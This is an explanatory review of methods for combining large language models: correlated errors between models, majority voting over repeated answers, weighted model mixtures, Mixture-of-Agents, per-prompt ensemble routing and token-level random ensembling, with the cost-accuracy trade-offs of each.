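The twelve models had an average accuracy of about 82%, and all twelve missed 107 questions. If their errors were independent, they would almost never all miss the same question, and a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, that would have happened on only about 20.

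Bradley (2024) found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that models' wrong answers are systematically correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

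When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

This measure shows how easily two wrong models can outvote a right one, though not how often two models miss the same questions. Suppose one member of a committee of three is right and the other two are wrong. If the two wrong models choose at random among three wrong options, they agree and win the vote a third of the time, compared with 60% of the time at Helm's average rate of agreement.

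When two models both got a question wrong, accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often than weak ones did. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts this agreement from the two models' accuracy and makers. For two Helm models from different companies, it predicts 74% agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same maker added only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions, where sharing a basic architecture added another 8. Using models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

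Some of this agreement would exist even among models with nothing in common. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and the questions that accurate models still miss may be those with the most plausible ones. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case two models that both choose the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the official answers to the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, and it judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. But no clinician confirmed these judgments, and Claude Opus 5.5 may share the other models' mistakes.

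When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, models less accurate than the grader got grades that were too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched the grader's wrong answer. Training a router on such grades may lead it to choose experts that share the grader's errors.

Overlapping errors limit the benefit of combining models even more when the models give numerical ratings. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. By the formula for correlated experts, no number of such models would be worth more than about 1.5 independent ones. The true limit is probably higher, because a human rater's mistake makes all the models seem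 to err in the same direction.

Adding a person to a committee of models may help more than adding another model, because a person and a model give the same wrong answer less often than two models do, as Zöller and colleagues found for diagnoses.

### Asking the same model many times

A committee can also consist of repeated answers from one model. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study the majority vote as the number of answers grows without limit. In that limit, the vote always gives the answer the model produces most often. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of calls and each wrong answer in at most 20%, a single call is right 40% of the time, but a vote over enough calls is almost always right. If the most frequent answer is wrong, adding calls makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

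The number of calls needed depends on the problem, so Komiyama and colleagues let it vary:

1. Ask the model for an answer and add it to the tally.
2. Estimate the probability P that the leading answer is the model's true favourite, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet.
3. Calculate the strength of the evidence as s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far.
4. Stop if this exceeds a chosen threshold or if the calls reach a maximum. Otherwise ask again.

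If the search has produced two different answers so far and the leading one has a 95% probability, the strength is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38. The search would stop there with a threshold of 30 but continue with a threshold of 100.

On 500 mathematics problems, this rule averaged three calls per problem and was as accurate as making ten calls for every problem. With an average of about ten calls, it was as accurate as making a hundred. Fees fall by less than the number of calls, because the rule stops early mainly on easy problems, which have short answers.

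### Mixing models in one vote

The same procedure works with several models. Each call goes to a model drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the most common answer is selected. Mixing helps when the models' most common wrong answers differ. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42, and two models each give it in 40% of calls. In another 45% of calls, the first model answers 105 and the second answers 17. Voting with either model alone would select its wrong answer. In an equal mixture, 42 still appears in 40% of calls, but 105 and 17 appear in only 22.5% each, so 42 is selected.

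The best weights here depend on how the models' wrong answers overlap, unlike the log-odds weights for independent experts. For each practice problem, Komiyama and colleagues work out which combinations of weights would make the right answer win the weighted vote. A standard optimisation program then finds weights that make the right answer win on as many problems as possible. This is feasible for about ten models and a thousand problems.

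On AIME2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy approached 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as the number of repeated answers from each model grew. Combining the two models' answers raised the limit to 93.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over GPT-OSS-20B alone is a single problem, and the researchers chose the weights using the same problems they scored. In a fairer test, they fitted weights on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one. The mixture equalled or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models, and the best model alone did better in the other 59. Because the 106 include ties, this is weak evidence that a designer can find useful weights in advance.

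### The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents

Voting requires answers that a program can count, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which another model reads the answers and writes a new one from them. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference reply, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Six open models combined this way scored 59.3% with one round of answers before the final synthesis and 65.1% with two, compared with 51.3% for WizardLM, a strong single model.

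The gain could come from having different models or simply from having several answers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, separated the two by replacing the six models' answers with six answers from WizardLM and keeping the same model for the synthesis. The score rose from 59.1% for the mixture to 65.7%. The 2024 paper had tried something similar without seeing this improvement, and Li and colleagues suspect that it used a weaker model to generate the answers.

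They then tested three models with different specialities: general knowledge, code and mathematics. The mixtures always contained six answers, in 13 different proportions.

| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model, merged by the general model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
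| Six answers from the best model, merged by the same model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% (three answers) |

For code and mathematics, even the best mixture was less accurate than a single answer from the specialist. The other two models' answers were much weaker on these tasks, and the model that merged the answers could not reliably identify which was correct. In more than 200 further experiments, Li and colleagues found that better answers and more varied answers both improved the result, but quality mattered more.

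Asking the best model the same question several times and merging its answers is also expensive for what it gains. In general knowledge, it takes six more calls than a single answer and gains 2.9 points, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 200 times the fee for one call. In mathematics, the model could not process six answers at once, so it merged only three. That took three extra calls and gained 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 1,300 times the fee.

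The comparison also gives the repeated-answer system some help from routing, because Li and colleagues chose the best model for each test. Without that choice, someone would have to identify a question as being about code before sending it to the code model six times. When they combined the three subjects into a single test designed to suit mixtures, two of the mixtures scored higher, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

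These results are compatible with those of Komiyama and colleagues. A weaker model can correct a stronger one if its most common wrong answers differ from the stronger model's and it is given a suitable weight. Adding the weaker model often does more harm than good when it supplies an arbitrary share of the answers and another model has to sort them out.

### Choosing a set of models for each prompt

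A system could decide for each prompt, the text that a user sends, whether it needs one model or several. Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, built such a system and named it PISA-E. It works in five steps:

1. Compare the prompt with groups of similar past prompts and estimate each model's chance of answering it correctly.
2. Rank the models by a score that combines this chance with the model's average fee.
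3. Form committees from the top one, three, five and so on, up to eleven, and calculate the chance that most members are right, treating their errors as independent.
4. Choose the committee with the highest value of α × (chance that most are right) + (1 − α) × (1 − relative cost).
5. Ask all its members at once and use the answer most similar in meaning to the others, giving more weight to the models with the best estimates.

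The designer sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives accuracy more weight. For example, if three models have estimated chances of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 of answering correctly, their majority vote has a chance of 0.845, which is 0.045 more than the best model alone. If all the models in the pool charge the same, each one adds 1/11 to the relative cost, so two more members add 0.18. The system then prefers one model when α is below about 0.8 and three when it is above. A change in α takes effect immediately, without retraining.

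Urso and colleagues tested the system on four collections of recorded model answers. They measured the area under the curve of performance against cost, so a system scores high if it performs well at many different prices. The table gives average scores for kinds of task that were in the training data and kinds that were not.

| Models per prompt | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Varies (PISA-E) | 39.4 | 26.3 |
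| Always one | 39.1 | 24.5 |
| Always three | 38.3 | 24.0 |
| Always five | 37.2 | 23.5 |
| Always eleven | 21.6 | 16.8 |

Always asking one model did better than asking any other fixed number, and varying the number added only 0.3 points on familiar tasks and 1.8 on new ones. On RouterBench, one of the four collections, always asking one model did better than varying the number. Choosing models for each prompt mattered much more on familiar tasks, where a version that ranked the models by their overall records and used that ranking for every prompt scored 5 points less. On new tasks that version scored only 0.9 points less, because the router had less relevant data to use.

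Committees look better when accuracy has priority. With α at 0.3, the system used one model for 84% of familiar prompts and scored 70.8% on the tests themselves, at 0.13 cents a prompt. With α at 1, where fees are ignored, it used 6.4 models on average and scored 75.3%, at 2.8 cents a prompt. The extra accuracy is worth buying if an error costs more than about 60 cents. Some of the gain probably comes from more expensive models rather than larger committees, since ignoring fees changes which models the system picks as well as how many.

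PISA-E has the same weakness as top-k deferral, because it builds committees from the top of a ranking and ignores the correlation between models' errors. Urso and colleagues tried a version that modelled this correlation. It scored 75.2% on familiar tasks, practically the same as the standard version, and 62.4% on new ones, 0.9 points lower. PISA-E normally chooses the final answer by similarity of meaning rather than strict majority, which may be why a better estimate of the majority's accuracy didn't help. Modelling the correlation did help when a separate model chose the final answer.

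A router that always picked the best model for each prompt would have scored 91.8% on familiar tasks at 0.73 cents a prompt. That is 16.5 points above PISA-E's best score, at about a quarter of the cost. Nobody can build this router, because it relies on knowing in advance which answers are right. But the gap is large enough that even a modest improvement in predicting which model will succeed could help more than extra votes.

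ThriftLLM, another recent method, also chooses which models to use and how many for each query, but it does so under a spending limit. Urso and colleagues note that it handles only classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list. A spending limit can make several cheap models preferable to one good one. With 4 cents to spend, a system could buy one answer that is right 85% of the time, or three answers at 1 cent each from independent models that are each right 78% of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right 87.6% of the time. If the three models' errors overlap as much as those in Kim and colleagues' data, the single answer may well be the better purchase.

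### Predicting the answers before choosing a model

Most routers choose a model based only on the question. In *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes ambiguous questions hard to route, because their difficulty may show only in the answers. Their router, Lookahead, therefore predicts something about each model's answer before choosing a model.

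The router is a small language model. During training, it receives each question with the actual answers of five larger models and a grade for each answer. It learns to reconstruct the answers and predict the grades at the same time, which forces it to form a compact numerical summary of what each model would probably write. For a new question, the router computes these summaries in one pass, uses them to predict the grades, and calls only the model with the highest predicted grade. It does not write the answers out, because that would be slow and would require a router about as capable as the models themselves.

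Huang and colleagues tested Lookahead on seven sets of questions covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. They scaled the results so that choosing a model at random scores 0 and choosing the best model for each question scores 100. Lookahead averaged 40.8, compared with 37.9 for the best earlier router and 13.4 for the best single model. Its score fell by 6.8 points when it was not trained to reconstruct answers.

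Much of the advantage over a single model seems to come from recognising the type of task. Lookahead scored the same as Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming specialist, on both programming tests, which suggests that it sent nearly every programming question to that model. On the harder mathematics test, it got 61.9% right, while the best model for that test got 62.2%. Its clearest gain over the best model for a given test was on AlpacaEval, where it scored 40.0% against 37.6%.

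The experiment also included a system that asked all five models and used a program trained to grade answers to choose among them. It averaged 48.8, eight points more than predicting the answers without seeing them. On the harder mathematics test it scored 67.1%, 5.2 points more than Lookahead. That gain would justify the four extra calls if an error cost more than about 77 times the fee for one call, or somewhat more once the cost of grading is included. On the programming tests, asking all five models gave worse results. The grading program often chose a wrong answer from another model over the specialist's right one, and on one test the system scored 83.5% while the specialist alone scored 87.2%.

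### Averaging models by calling one at random

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A common way to combine models is to average these probabilities and draw from the average. This seems to require running every model at every step.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, show that it doesn't. The system can pick one model at random for each token and draw the token from that model alone. If the first model gives the next token "benign" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5, their average is 0.7. Tossing a coin to choose the model gives "benign" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.7. In general, if the system chooses model i with probability λᵢ, the chance of producing token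 y is

Σ λᵢ × (probability that model i gives to y),

which is the definition of the weighted average. The same holds at every later step, so complete texts also have the same distribution under both methods.

At each turn, a model first has to process the tokens that other models have written since its last turn. It can do this in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token. With three models of different designs, running all of them at every step produced 17 tokens a second, calling one at random produced 46, and using a single model produced 54.

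The two methods were nearly equally accurate, as expected from the proof. On school mathematics problems, the better of two models scored 79.8% alone, the average of the two scored 83.1%, and the random calls scored 83.0%. On a test of general knowledge, both methods scored slightly below the better model when limited to the five most probable tokens at each step. Fu and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result, so the gains may be a little too high.

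Calling one model at random does not reproduce the gain from a vote, because it draws only one answer from the models' averaged distribution. In the earlier example, two models each gave the right answer, 42, in 40% of calls, but each gave a different wrong answer more often. Calling one of them at random gives 42 in 40% of cases, no better than either model alone. A vote over many such calls would almost always choose 42, because it is the most common answer across the two models. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, in general, a system making only one call to one model can do no better than always calling the most accurate model.

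This proof covers systems that choose a model once and keep it for the whole answer, so the gain on the mathematics problems does not contradict it. Fu and colleagues' system can change models at every token, so one model may continue reasoning that another began. The resulting answer can be better than either model would have written alone, but it is not guaranteed to be.

The shortcut also fails if the system always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. Suppose the first model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. B has the highest average probability, 0.4, but a randomly chosen model would pick A or C. To find B, the system has to run both models, just as a majority vote requires generating several complete answers.
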